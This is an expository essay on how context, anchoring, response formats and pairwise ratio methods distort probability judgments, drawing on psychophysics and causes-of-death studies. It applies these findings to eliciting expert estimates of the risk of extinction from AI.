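A 4 kg box among boxes of 1, 2, 3 and 11 kg lies 30% of the way from the lightest to the heaviest (R) and outweighs three of the other four (F = 75%). Its score is the average of R and F if both count equally, which is 52.5%. Among boxes of 1, 9, 10 and 11 kg, R is still 30%, but F falls to 25% and the score to 27.5%, so the same box feels heavier in the first set than in the second. The dispute about the survey with 33 answer options concerned a similar effect, with the range of answers in place of the range of boxes.

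### Whether people have an absolute scale at all

Stewart and colleagues go further and conclude that people don't use any lasting scale of absolute magnitudes in these tasks. In their relative judgment model, a person compares each tone only with the one before. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the answer is 6. Errors arise in the model because people confuse the latest difference with earlier ones.

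Stewart and colleagues tested the model by giving the 19 students false feedback on 5% of trials, showing a "correct answer" that was one step off. If people work from the previous tone and its number, their next answer should also be off by one step. It shifted by 0.57 of a step on average. Answers shifted even when the false feedback confirmed a wrong answer. Someone with an absolute scale would have no reason to adjust it in that case, though they might after being told they were wrong. The researchers think the shift was less than a full step because people also remember a little of the tone before last.

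Guest and colleagues disagree with the relative judgment model. They had students name eight line lengths and also match a line to one of eight others on the screen. Both tasks produced similar confusions and the best results at the ends of the range, which suggests that people compare each line with remembered examples. In a second experiment, people said how many steps separated each line from the previous one. The relative judgment model assumes that people make this comparison all the time, but they did it poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in the naming task. Supporters of a rival model have explained the false-feedback result by assuming that feedback refreshes people's memory of the ends of the range. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, had earlier answered other critics by showing that the relative judgment model could predict better performance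 after large jumps between tones, although it underestimated the effect.

Expert elicitation is compatible with either theory, because in both of them people judge an item against other items. But comparisons are not always easy. In the experiment on line lengths, people had trouble saying how much two lines differed when they could no longer see one of them.

### An arbitrary start with orderly answers

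In the relative judgment model, people who get no feedback treat their last answer as if it were correct, so an arbitrary first answer would affect all the later ones. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, found something close to this with prices. Fifty-five business students saw six products and said whether they would buy each one for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real sale might follow. The table compares the average offers of the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

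| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much for wine as students with low numbers, but both groups offered about 1.35 times as much for the rare bottle as for the average one. One group offered 1.9 times as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, and the other offered 2.1 times as much. The term "coherent arbitrariness" describes this pattern, in which the overall level of the offers is arbitrary but their relative sizes are orderly.

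The pattern is less orderly across different kinds of product. Students with low numbers offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the trackball, while students with high numbers offered much less. This could be chance, since each fifth had only eleven students. But AI and nuclear war may be like chocolates and trackballs, which are harder to compare than two wines.

In another experiment, 132 people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents wanted 40. The ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same in every group, but the groups' price levels did not converge over nine rounds.

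In an auction where groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for hearing the noise, each group's bids converged, but on a level that still depended on its arbitrary starting number. A panel of experts who share their estimates of AI risk could likewise converge without getting closer to the truth. The ratios were also less stable in the auction. People who started from 10 cents wanted 2.8 times as much for 60 seconds as for 10, while people who started from a dollar wanted 4.5 times as much.

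Ranking was the most robust method. In a version with longer noises, students whose social security numbers began with high digits demanded $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for the others. The students then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the digits had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found a very weak effect for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of another supposed failure to replicate were entirely consistent with the original. In the broadest check, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon,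 Fong and Dimoka (2019) ran three new experiments and combined their data with earlier studies. They found a real effect that varied in size and was larger when the arbitrary numbers were within the range of prices people would plausibly pay. Almost any probability of extinction by AI from 0.001% to 50% is plausible to somebody, so the first number people see could strongly influence their estimates.

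### Percentages, ratios and differences of the same dots

Unlike a price, the percentage of white dots in a square has a right answer. Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum (1990), in *Judgments of Proportions*, showed 48 students 36 squares, each with 5 to 40 white dots and 40 to 301 black ones. Every student judged the percentage of white dots, the percentage of black dots, the ratio of black dots to white, and the difference between the number of black dots and the number of white ones.

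This design can reveal whether people do what the question asks. One square had 5 white and 40 black dots, and another had 40 white and 201 black. The first had the higher ratio of black to white dots (8 against about 5), but the second had the larger difference (161 against 35). Someone who subtracted even when asked for a ratio would rank the squares the same way on both questions. The students ranked the squares differently by ratio than by difference, and their percentage judgments gave nearly the same order as their ratio judgments, so they seem to have judged real ratios.

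Their answers were still inaccurate. Of the 48 students, 98% overestimated the small percentages and underestimated the large ones. Varey and colleagues could explain all four sets of answers with a single set of impressions, in which the less common dots seemed too numerous relative to the more common ones. For example, if 10 white dots feel like 12 and 190 black dots feel like 150, a person will judge 7.4% of the dots to be white when the truth is 5%, and will put the ratio of black dots to white dots at 12.5 when the truth is 19. The two answers are consistent with each other but both are wrong, because changing the format did not correct the impressions they were based on.

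The second experiment varied the context. One group of students saw mostly squares with about 5% white dots, and another saw mostly squares with nearly half. Both groups also judged the same 20 test squares. For a test square with 17% white dots, the average answer was 32% in the first group and 21% in the second. Range-frequency theory predicts this difference because 17% ranks higher among the squares the first group saw.

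The first group judged squares with 17% white dots to have 30.5% on average, while the second judged squares with 23% to have 25.3%. Comparing these averages would suggest, absurdly, that 17% looks like more than 23%, even though both groups gave higher answers for higher percentages. Varey and colleagues therefore prefer to compare answers from the same people.

In the AI surveys, extinction through loss of control had a higher mean probability than extinction through AI in general, but different people answered the two questions. Each group may have judged its risk against a different set of other dangers. If so, the same researchers might have put the two risks in the right order had they answered both questions.

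### When people who give ratios are really subtracting

The dots were a favourable case. In earlier work, Michael Birnbaum and other colleagues had asked people to judge both ratios and differences for many kinds of impression, including the loudness of tones, the heaviness of weights and the likeableness of people described by adjectives. Both sets of answers ranked the pairs in the same order. People seemed to subtract in both tasks and then report the result as a ratio when asked for one.

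Birnbaum argues that this happens because these impressions have no zero. East has no starting point, so it makes no sense to ask how many times as far east one American city is as another. When people had to answer that question, their "ratios" ranked pairs of cities in the same order as their judgments of difference. Distances between cities do have a zero, and people's judgments of the ratios and differences between distances followed different orders, as actual ratios and differences do.

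When people are asked for ratios but actually judge differences, their answers depend heavily on the examples in the instructions. Varey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the ratio of 290 grams to 20 grams (actually 14.5) to be 8 when the largest example was 8, and 32 when it was 32. In another experiment, people judged a doctor to have either 4 or 64 times the prestige of a rubbish collector, again depending on the largest example. An interviewer who explains a ratio question about AI with "for example, twice as likely" may therefore get different ratios from one who says "for example, a hundred times as likely".

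Probability has a true zero, as distance does, so its ratios make sense in principle. But an expert's general sense of danger may be more like prestige, which has no clear zero. Researchers could test this with a few risks. Suppose an expert gives four dangers probabilities of 8%, 4%, 1% and 0.1%. The first two have the larger difference (4 percentage points against 0.9), but the last two have the larger ratio (10 against 2). If researchers then ask the expert directly for the ratio and the difference within each pair, and both sets of answers rank the pairs in the same order, the expert is probably not judging ratios.

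### The log-odds model

Psychologists often describe the tendency to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones with a model that Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney published in 2012. As Ren, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, write it, the model is

λ(π) = γ × λ(p) + (1 − γ) × λ(p₀), where λ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Here p is the true probability or proportion, π is the judged one and λ is the logarithm of the odds. The slope γ measures how much people compress the scale. If γ is 1, they judge correctly, and if it is below 1, they overestimate small values and underestimate large ones. The crossover point p₀ is the one value between 0 and 1 that they get right, and it sets how high or low their answers are overall. The table shows the judgments the model predicts for two events with true probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and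 1 in 100.

| Slope γ | Crossover p₀ | Judged, true value 0.01% | Judged, true value 1% | Ratio (true ratio 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.99% | 9.1% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.33% | 3.2% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.06% | 2.5% | 39 |

Lowering the crossover from 50% to 10% cuts both answers by about two thirds but hardly changes the ratio between them. Raising the slope changes the ratio as well. For small probabilities the model simplifies to

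π₁ / π₂ ≈ (p₁ / p₂)^γ,

and p₀ drops out. Anything that affects only the crossover therefore moves the level of a person's estimates and leaves their relative structure almost alone. Anything that affects the slope changes the ratios too, but the order stays the same as long as γ is above zero.

Context can affect both. Ren and colleagues had 64 students judge the share of dots in a target colour under four conditions. Answers were higher overall when most of the shares were very small. The students compressed the scale more when most of the shares were extreme, either very small or very large. People also differ. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, most of the 22 subjects overestimated small proportions, but a few underestimated them. An expert who underestimates small proportions would have a slope above 1 and would exaggerate the ratios between risks.

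The model describes the distortion but doesn't explain it, and newer papers disagree about the cause. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* keeps the log-odds scale but assumes that people can represent only a limited range of it. If this is right, all chances below some point feel the same, including 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (Bedi, 2025) attributes the distortion to the ends of the scale, which push noisy estimates inwards. Adding a boundary at 50% shifted people's valuations of lotteries by about 15%.

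### From dots to catastrophes

These theories predict that changing the response format, the examples or the other risks on the list will greatly change people's estimates of AI risk. The ratio between their estimates for AI and another danger should change less, and the order of the two should change least. The almost millionfold drop in the survey of the public fits the first prediction. An experiment in which ratios changed as much as percentages would count against the second.

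The way a question is asked can also change how people rank things. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, had students judge the same gambles in different contexts and with different ways of responding. Context changed the numbers but hardly changed the order, whereas students who rated how attractive the gambles were ranked them differently from students who named a price. The researchers propose that people add the chance and the amount when they rate a gamble but multiply them when they price it. How worrying an AI danger seems also depends on both its chance and the amount of harm, so experts may rank dangers differently when asked about worry than when asked about probability alone.

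An instrument can measure a light's intensity, but a one-off catastrophe has no equivalent measurement, so nobody can work out an expert's slope and crossover by comparing answers about extinction with the truth. The slope strongly affects the level. With the crossover at 50%, an answer of 5% corresponds to a true probability of about 2.5% if the slope is 0.8, but only 0.3% if it is 0.5. Researchers could estimate both numbers from dangers with known frequencies, such as causes of death, and use them to correct the expert's answers about AI. But Varey and colleagues warn that no single correction works in every context, so one based on causes of death may not work for extinction.

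Two students who look at the same dots have the same evidence, so at least one of them is wrong if their answers differ, but two AI researchers may have different information. The wide spread of answers in the AI surveys could come from that, from distortion or from both, and psychophysics can't separate the two. Its findings apply best to someone who types 5% into a survey box after a few seconds' thought, and have little bearing on an expert who works out a probability step by step from an explicit model.

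Pricing wine is a closer parallel to estimating the probability of extinction than judging lights is, because no instrument can measure that probability or what a bottle is worth to a particular student. But the students knew from the descriptions which wine was better. Experts have nothing comparable to show them whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction, so their ranking could be less stable than the wine results suggest.

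## What ratio judgments determine and what they leave open

An analyst needs at least one more number to get probabilities from ratio judgments. The ratios are also rarely fully consistent with one another, so the analyst first has to fit them to a single scale.

### From a table of ratios to a scale

Suppose an expert judges that AI is 6 times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, that nuclear war is half as likely as an engineered pandemic to do so, and that AI is 4 times as likely as the pandemic. The first two answers imply that AI is 6 × 0.5 = 3 times as likely as the pandemic, which contradicts the third. The answers alone don't show which of them is wrong.

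The table gives the likelihood of each row's event as a multiple of each column's. The expert supplied the three numbers above the diagonal, and those below it are their reciprocals.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Geometric mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2.88 |
| Nuclear war | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.44 |
| Pandemic | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0.79 |

Each event's weight is the geometric mean of its row,

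w(i) = (a(i,1) × a(i,2) × … × a(i,n))^(1/n),

where a(i,j) is how many times as likely event i is as event j, and n is the number of events. AI's weight is the cube root of 1 × 6 × 4, or 2.88. Dividing one weight by another gives the fitted ratios. AI is 6.6 times as likely as nuclear war and 3.6 times as likely as the pandemic, and nuclear war is 0.55 times as likely as the pandemic. These do fit together, since 6.6 × 0.55 is 3.6.

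The method splits the disagreement evenly. The direct answer of 4 was 1.33 times the 3 implied by the chain, and the fit changes each judgment by the cube root of 1.33, which is 1.10. It multiplies the 6 and the 0.5 by 1.10 and divides the 4 by 1.10. Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski (2026), in *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*, treat the problem as a linear regression on logarithms:

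log a(i,j) = log w(i) − log w(j) + error.

When the expert has compared every pair, the geometric means are the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on a logarithmic scale, where an answer twice the right one counts as just as wrong as an answer half of it. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*, Por and Budescu (2017) used geometric means to extract probabilities from people's comparisons.

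### Saaty's alternative

Thomas Saaty, who introduced a popular method for setting priorities called the Analytic Hierarchy Process in 1977, calculated the weights differently. His weights solve the equations

λ × w(i) = a(i,1) × w(1) + … + a(i,n) × w(n),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table. If the ratios are consistent, λ equals the number of events, and otherwise it is larger. Saaty measured inconsistency by (λ − n)/(n − 1), divided by the average of the same quantity for tables filled in at random. He accepted tables that scored below 0.1. The expert above scores about 0.01 and passes easily. The threshold is lenient, because with three events it accepts a direct answer up to about 2.6 times the one implied by the chain.

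Saaty's weights and the geometric means are always the same for three events but can differ for four or more. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes five faults in Saaty's method that the geometric mean avoids. For example, asking how much *less* likely each event is, instead of how much more likely, can change which event ranks first, even in a table that passes Saaty's threshold. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (Csató and Petróczy, 2019) shows that raising one comparison in an event's favour can lower that event's weight. This was uncommon in the paper's simulations, even in heavily inconsistent tables.

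The choice of method probably matters much less than the quality of the answers. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement* (Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri) applied both methods to comparisons made by 69 students, and the two sets of weights were indistinguishable on the paper's graphs.

### From the scale to probabilities

The weights 2.88, 0.44 and 0.79 are not probabilities, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves every ratio unchanged.

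One known probability settles the level:

p(AI) = p(nuclear war) × w(AI) / w(nuclear war).

The table shows the results for three different probabilities of extinction by nuclear war.

| Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.66% | 0.94% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 36% | 132% | 188% |

The last row is impossible because a ratio cannot be larger than 1 divided by the baseline risk, as *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* explains for diseases. If nuclear war has a probability of 20%, nothing can be more than 5 times as likely, so an expert who gives both 20% for nuclear war and a ratio of 6.6 has made a mistake. The ratio alone implies that the probability of nuclear war is at most about 15%. This limit is too high to be of much use, since it is 150 times the 0.1% in the first row.

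If the known probability is wrong, the estimate for AI catastrophe will be wrong by the same factor. If the analyst uses 0.1% for nuclear war and the right figure is 0.01%, the estimate will be ten times too high, however many careful comparisons the expert made.

Using several reference events makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The method of Kułakowski and colleagues allows this as long as a comparison, or a chain of comparisons, links every unknown event to a reference event. Suppose the expert says that AI catastrophe is 6 times as likely as nuclear war, which the analyst puts at 0.1%, and 1,500 times as likely as an asteroid impact, which the analyst puts at 1 in a million. The two comparisons give 0.6% and 0.15% for AI catastrophe, and their geometric mean is 0.3%. If one reference value is ten times too high, the result is only about three times too high. The fourfold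 gap between the two estimates also shows the analyst that at least one of the ratios or reference values is wrong.

Kułakowski and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the weights, but they treat the reference values as exact, so the intervals reflect only the scatter in the expert's comparisons. In their worked example, which has eleven comparisons and three reference values, that scatter alone gives one weight a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.49.

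In some fields a suitable reference is easy to find. Schocken (1988), in *Ratio-Scale Elicitation of Degrees of Belief*, wanted doctors to compare how likely various symptoms are in a patient with heart disease, and suggested adding to the list that the patient is male, because the share of heart patients who are men is well known. Engineers can calibrate such a scale with two tasks whose failure rates they know. For AI catastrophe, the analyst has to use either a similar event whose probability is disputed, such as extinction by nuclear war, or a well-measured but very different one, such as death by lightning.

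### Adding "no catastrophe" to the list

Ratios give probabilities without a known reference if exactly one of the events must happen, because the probabilities then add to 100%. Dividing each weight in the example by the total gives 70% for AI, 19% for the pandemic and 11% for nuclear war. It is more sensible to read these as conditional probabilities, so that if one of the three causes extinction, there is a 70% chance that it is AI. They would be the overall probabilities of extinction from each cause only if one of the three were certain to cause it. Even the conditional reading assumes that the causes do not overlap, and a pandemic designed by an AI system would count under both AI and the pandemic.

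If these three are the only possible causes of extinction, adding "no extinction" completes the list. Suppose the expert says that no extinction is 150 times as likely as extinction by AI. Together with the fitted ratios, this gives 0.66% for AI, 0.18% for the pandemic, 0.10% for nuclear war and 99.06% for no extinction. But the figure of 150 alone sets the overall level of the extinction probabilities. If the list contained only extinction by AI and its absence, the ratio between them would be the odds of extinction by AI. Asking for the comparison with "no extinction" is the same as asking for the probability directly, but in another response format, and an expert who has no good answer to one question is unlikely to have a good answer to the other.

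The comparison is also hard to make. Saaty advised against comparing items that differ too much, and his scale stops at 9. An expert limited to that scale would need to chain at least three comparisons, using other events as intermediate steps, to reach a ratio of 150. If each of three comparisons were 1.5 times too high, the final ratio would be about 3.4 times too high.

### Ratios of odds

An analyst can avoid results such as 132% by asking for ratios of odds. If the reference event has probability r and the other event's odds are R times as high, the other event's probability is

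p = r × R / (1 + r × (R − 1)),

a conversion that also appears in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*. It never exceeds 100%. With nuclear war at 20% and R at 6.6, AI comes to 62%. With nuclear war at 0.1%, AI comes to 0.66%, the same as before.

Using odds keeps each probability below 100%, but the total can still exceed 100%. With nuclear war at 20%, the pandemic comes to 31%, and the three add up to 113%, which is impossible if they are mutually exclusive. The expert must also know that the question is about odds. If an expert means that AI is 6 times as *probable* as nuclear war, treating the 6 as a ratio of odds misstates their judgment, though only very slightly when the risks are small.

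### Which mistakes each format can reveal

Ratios and direct probabilities are open to different coherence checks.

| Check | Ratios between separate dangers | Direct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| If A is 6 times as likely as B, B is 1/6 as likely as A | Can fail | Cannot fail |
| Chains of three ratios agree | Can fail | Cannot fail |
| Probabilities of all possible outcomes add to 100% | Cannot fail | Can fail |
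| A part is no likelier than the whole | Does not apply | Can fail |

An expert who gives 0.6% for AI, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.2% for the pandemic implies ratios of 6 for AI to nuclear war, 0.5 for nuclear war to the pandemic and 3 for AI to the pandemic. The first two ratios multiply to give the third, as they would for any three percentages above zero, because all three ratios are calculated from the same three numbers. Likewise, weights always add to 100% after the analyst divides them by their total.

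If the analyst fills in the lower half of the table with reciprocals, as in the example, the first check is meaningless because the expert cannot fail it. To use that check, the analyst has to ask about the same pair in both directions, preferably some time apart.

Ratio judgments can test whether estimates for a part and its whole are consistent only if the list includes both. In the AI surveys, the mean estimate was higher for loss of control than for AI in general, even though loss of control is only one part of the risk from AI. A list that compared AI only with nuclear war and pandemics could not have revealed this inconsistency. Similarly, if extinction by AI is 6 times as likely as extinction by nuclear war, and the two exclude each other, then extinction by either must be 7 times as likely as extinction by nuclear war alone. An expert who answers 5 has made an error that no chain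 of ratios between separate dangers would reveal.

### Random error and shared bias

Nine ratios are enough to put ten dangers on a scale, but an expert could compare all 45 pairs. In *Ratio-Scale Elicitation of Degrees of Support*, Schocken argues that the extra questions are worth asking because they give the analyst several estimates of each ratio. The analyst could instead correct the answers with the expert until they are consistent with each other, but Schocken thinks this soon becomes impractical with more than three items.

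How much the extra questions help depends on the kind of error. Suppose every judgment has an independent random error with standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale. If the expert compares all pairs of n events, the standard deviation of a fitted ratio is

σ × √(2/n).

With eight events and 28 comparisons, this is half of σ. If single judgments are typically wrong by a factor of 2, the fitted ratios are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4.

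Schocken illustrates the method with three symptoms that have true probabilities of 80%, 20% and 10%. The true ratios are 4 for the first to the second, 8 for the first to the third, and 2 for the second to the third. His imaginary expert judges them to be 5, 6 and 3. Fitting these judgments, with the 20% taken as known, gives estimates of 74%, 20% and 9%, which he calls surprisingly good.

But the errors in this example partly cancel. If the expert had said 5, 12 and 2.4, the answers would have been consistent, since 5 × 2.4 is 12, but less accurate, since the first symptom would have come out at 100% instead of 80%.

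Averaging cannot remove an error that affects many of the judgments in the same way. Suppose the expert in the opening example had given the consistent answers 6, 0.5 and 3. The table shows three sets of true ratios that could have produced these answers.

| Expert | AI to nuclear war | Nuclear war to pandemic | AI to pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every ratio correctly | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Exaggerates AI threefold | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
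| Reports the square root of every ratio | 36 | 0.25 | 9 |

All three experts give the same answers and pass the same checks. The third behaves like someone with a slope of 0.5 in the log-odds model, and a question about two reference events of known probability could reveal this. Asking more experts would help only if they had different biases.

Some biases do make ratio judgments inconsistent, so an analyst can detect them. Bernasconi and colleagues asked 69 students which of two Italian cities was farther from Milan and how many times as far, on a scale from 1 to 9, and paid them for accuracy. Most students underestimated the ratios, especially the larger ones. For example, a student might correctly judge city A to be twice as far as B, and B twice as far as C, but judge A to be only three times as far as C, which contradicts the ratio of 4 that the first two answers imply. Bernasconi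 and colleagues conclude that this underestimation caused most of the inconsistency in the answers, and random error only a little. An analyst who treated the inconsistency as random error would have averaged the answers without correcting for the underestimation.

Expert answers can be far less consistent than those in the examples above. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (NunoSempere, 2022), six researchers in the effective altruism movement compared the value of 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one piece was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but the same researcher answered 33 when comparing the two directly. The six ranked the pieces in fairly similar orders, but the ratio between the most and least valuable pieces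 was about 100,000 for one researcher and several trillion for another.

These were judgments of value, and the researchers spent only an hour or two on them. They are still a reason for caution with questions about AI risk, which also concern things that people rarely compare in numbers. Averaging 400 and 33 gives a single figure without showing that the figure is meaningful.

### What a fair comparison would need

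A researcher comparing the coherence of the two formats needs a test that both can fail. Counting broken chains would not work because direct probabilities never produce any, and neither would checking whether all the outcomes add to 100%, since ratios always pass.

One way to test whether an expert's judgments are coherent is to ask about combined events. Suppose an expert gives direct probabilities of 0.8% for extinction by AI, 0.1% for extinction by nuclear war and 0.6% for extinction by either. If the two events are mutually exclusive, their separate probabilities add up to 0.9%, which is 1.5 times the probability given for either. In the ratio format, the same expert says that extinction by AI is 4 times as likely as the reference pandemic, extinction by nuclear war half as likely, and extinction by either 3 times as likely. The separate ratios add up to 4.5, which is again 1.5 times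 the ratio given for either. The expert's answers are equally incoherent in both formats, and the researcher can see this without knowing the true probabilities.

The researcher should also measure coherence before fitting a scale, because fitted ratios always agree with one another. Software can enforce some consistency too. NunoSempere's researchers used a program that sorted the pieces as they went along, so no researcher could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

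Each format should also get the same number of answers. Five dangers give ten pairs to compare but only five percentages to estimate. If the ratios then prove more accurate, it may be only because the researcher averaged twice as many judgments. Asking for each percentage twice would make the numbers equal, although people may remember their first answers.

Coarse answers can also match objective probabilities more often than precise ones do, even if the beliefs behind them are no more accurate. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) compared people's probability estimates with ranks that expressed how strongly they disbelieved each possibility. In one condition, 56% of the ranks agreed with the objective probabilities, against 31% of the probability estimates. The ranks may have captured people's beliefs better. But when several possibilities are equally likely, it is also easier to give them all the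 same rank than to give each exactly the right percentage.

Researchers have only recently begun to agree on how to measure coherence. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) wrote in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* that no good stand-alone measure existed, and they developed a questionnaire. It measures how well a person understands and applies the rules of probability, so to compare formats, researchers would still need to give the same people, or randomly chosen groups, the same events in both formats.

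## Judged causes of death checked against statistics

Public health statistics show how many people die of each cause, so researchers can check whether judgments that agree with one another are also accurate. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death. Some people judged how many times more common one cause was than another, and others estimated the number of deaths from each cause. Their answers were very consistent but often far from the recorded figures.

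### Ratios for 106 pairs

The causes ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. The researchers showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students in Eugene, Oregon, and to 77 local members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. A scale from 1 to 1,000,000 at the top of the answer sheet showed that very large ratios were allowed.

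The students chose the right cause in 71% of pairs and the League members in 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, and often wrong when the difference was smaller. But most students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many, and that botulism killed more than lightning, which killed 52 times as many.

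The students and League members did much worse at estimating the size of the ratios. Motor accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the geometric mean of the answers was 356 for students and about 100 for League members. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' mean was only 106. The median student was wrong by an average factor of 22.5, and the median League member by 17.6.

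The students' means roughly followed the curve

judged ratio = 1.4 × (true ratio)^0.57,

so a true ratio of 100 typically became 19, and one of 10,000 became about 270. The League members' exponent was 0.70. Reluctance to write large numbers doesn't explain this, because another 111 students who compared how often English words appear in print had an exponent of almost exactly 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest instead that people may start from a typical value and adjust it too little, or that they may recall similar numbers of deaths from rare and common causes.

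### A consistent chain in the wrong order

The pairs included 18 sets of three causes in which people had compared each cause with the other two. The table shows the students' geometric means for one set.

| Comparison | Judged ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents to stroke | 26.3 | 0.54 |
| Stroke to emphysema | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| All accidents to emphysema | 269 | 5.2 |

The first two judgments imply that accidents kill 26.3 × 10.5 = 276 times as many people as emphysema, and the students' direct answer was 269, so their judgments were nearly consistent. But they ranked accidents first and stroke second, when stroke actually kills nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined.

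Nearly all of the error comes from accidents, which the students exaggerated about fiftyfold relative to both other causes. The chain still multiplies correctly, as it did for the imaginary expert who exaggerated AI threefold relative to both nuclear war and the pandemic. The League members made the same mistake on a smaller scale, exaggerating accidents 14-fold relative to stroke and 21-fold relative to emphysema.

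Across all 18 sets, the correlation between the direct ratio and the product of the other two (both on a logarithmic scale) was 0.99 for the students and 0.97 for the League members. These figures describe group averages, in which much of individuals' random error cancels out. The median individual ranked 17 of the 18 sets without a contradiction, but someone choosing at random would be expected to manage 13 or 14.

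The same study provides evidence that more consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. Besides comparing words, participants compared how many Americans work in various occupations.

| What the students compared | Correlation of judged with true ratios | Correlation of direct ratios with chains |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Occupations | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Causes of death | 0.69 | 0.99 |

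Causes of death had the most consistent chains but the least accurate ratios, so anyone who trusted the most consistent answers would have chosen the least accurate set. The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the spread of true ratios differed between subjects.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report two studies of whether people with more coherent probabilities are better calibrated. People are well calibrated if, for example, events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Neither study found a relationship between coherence and calibration.

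### The same deaths with a different reference event

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 students to estimate the number of deaths from each cause. They told 40 of the students that motor accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth, so a student who knew the correct ratios would have reached about the same estimates from either one.

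The group with the larger reference number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The table gives geometric means, which exclude four students with extreme answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate from motor accidents | Estimate from electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
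| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Estimates were typically about twice as high in the group that started from motor accidents. The difference was larger for the rarest causes, often a factor of three to five, and small for the most common. The choice of reference therefore changed some of the ratios between estimates as well as their overall level. One group's estimates made cancer 125 times as deadly as botulism and the other's made it about 500 times as deadly, while the true ratio was 164,000. The two groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order, with much the same mistakes. Both thought cancer killed about twice as many people as heart disease, when the reverse was true.

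Each group also estimated the other group's reference event. Students who started from motor accidents thought they killed 85 times as many people as electrocution, while those who started from electrocution put the ratio at 34. The true ratio was 54. The estimated ratio depended on which event students started from, although it should have been the same either way.

The researchers suggest that people start from the number they are given and don't adjust it enough. Ariely and colleagues found something similar with social security numbers and the price of wine, but those numbers were irrelevant to the price, whereas the death counts in this experiment were true and useful. An interviewer who asks about AI risk relative to a common danger may therefore get a higher estimate than one who uses a rare danger, even if both reference probabilities are correct.

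### Ratios against estimates

The researchers compared the two tasks on the same 106 pairs by calculating the ratio implied by each pair of death estimates. Judged ratios were less accurate than these implied ratios when the true ratio was below 10 to 1, and more accurate when it was 10 to 1 or higher.

| Pair | True ratio | Judged ratio | Implied by estimates (motor accidents) | Implied by estimates (electrocution) |
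|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor accidents to diabetes | 1.4 | 356 | 23 | 33 |
| Stroke to botulism | 102,000 | 106 | 28 | 54 |
| Heart disease to smallpox vaccination | 90,000 | 3,610 | 682 | 1,536 |

In all three pairs, people gave a more extreme ratio when asked for it directly. If people generally do this, it would explain the result, because moving an estimate further from 1 increases the error on small ratios, which people exaggerate, and reduces it on large ratios, which they underestimate.

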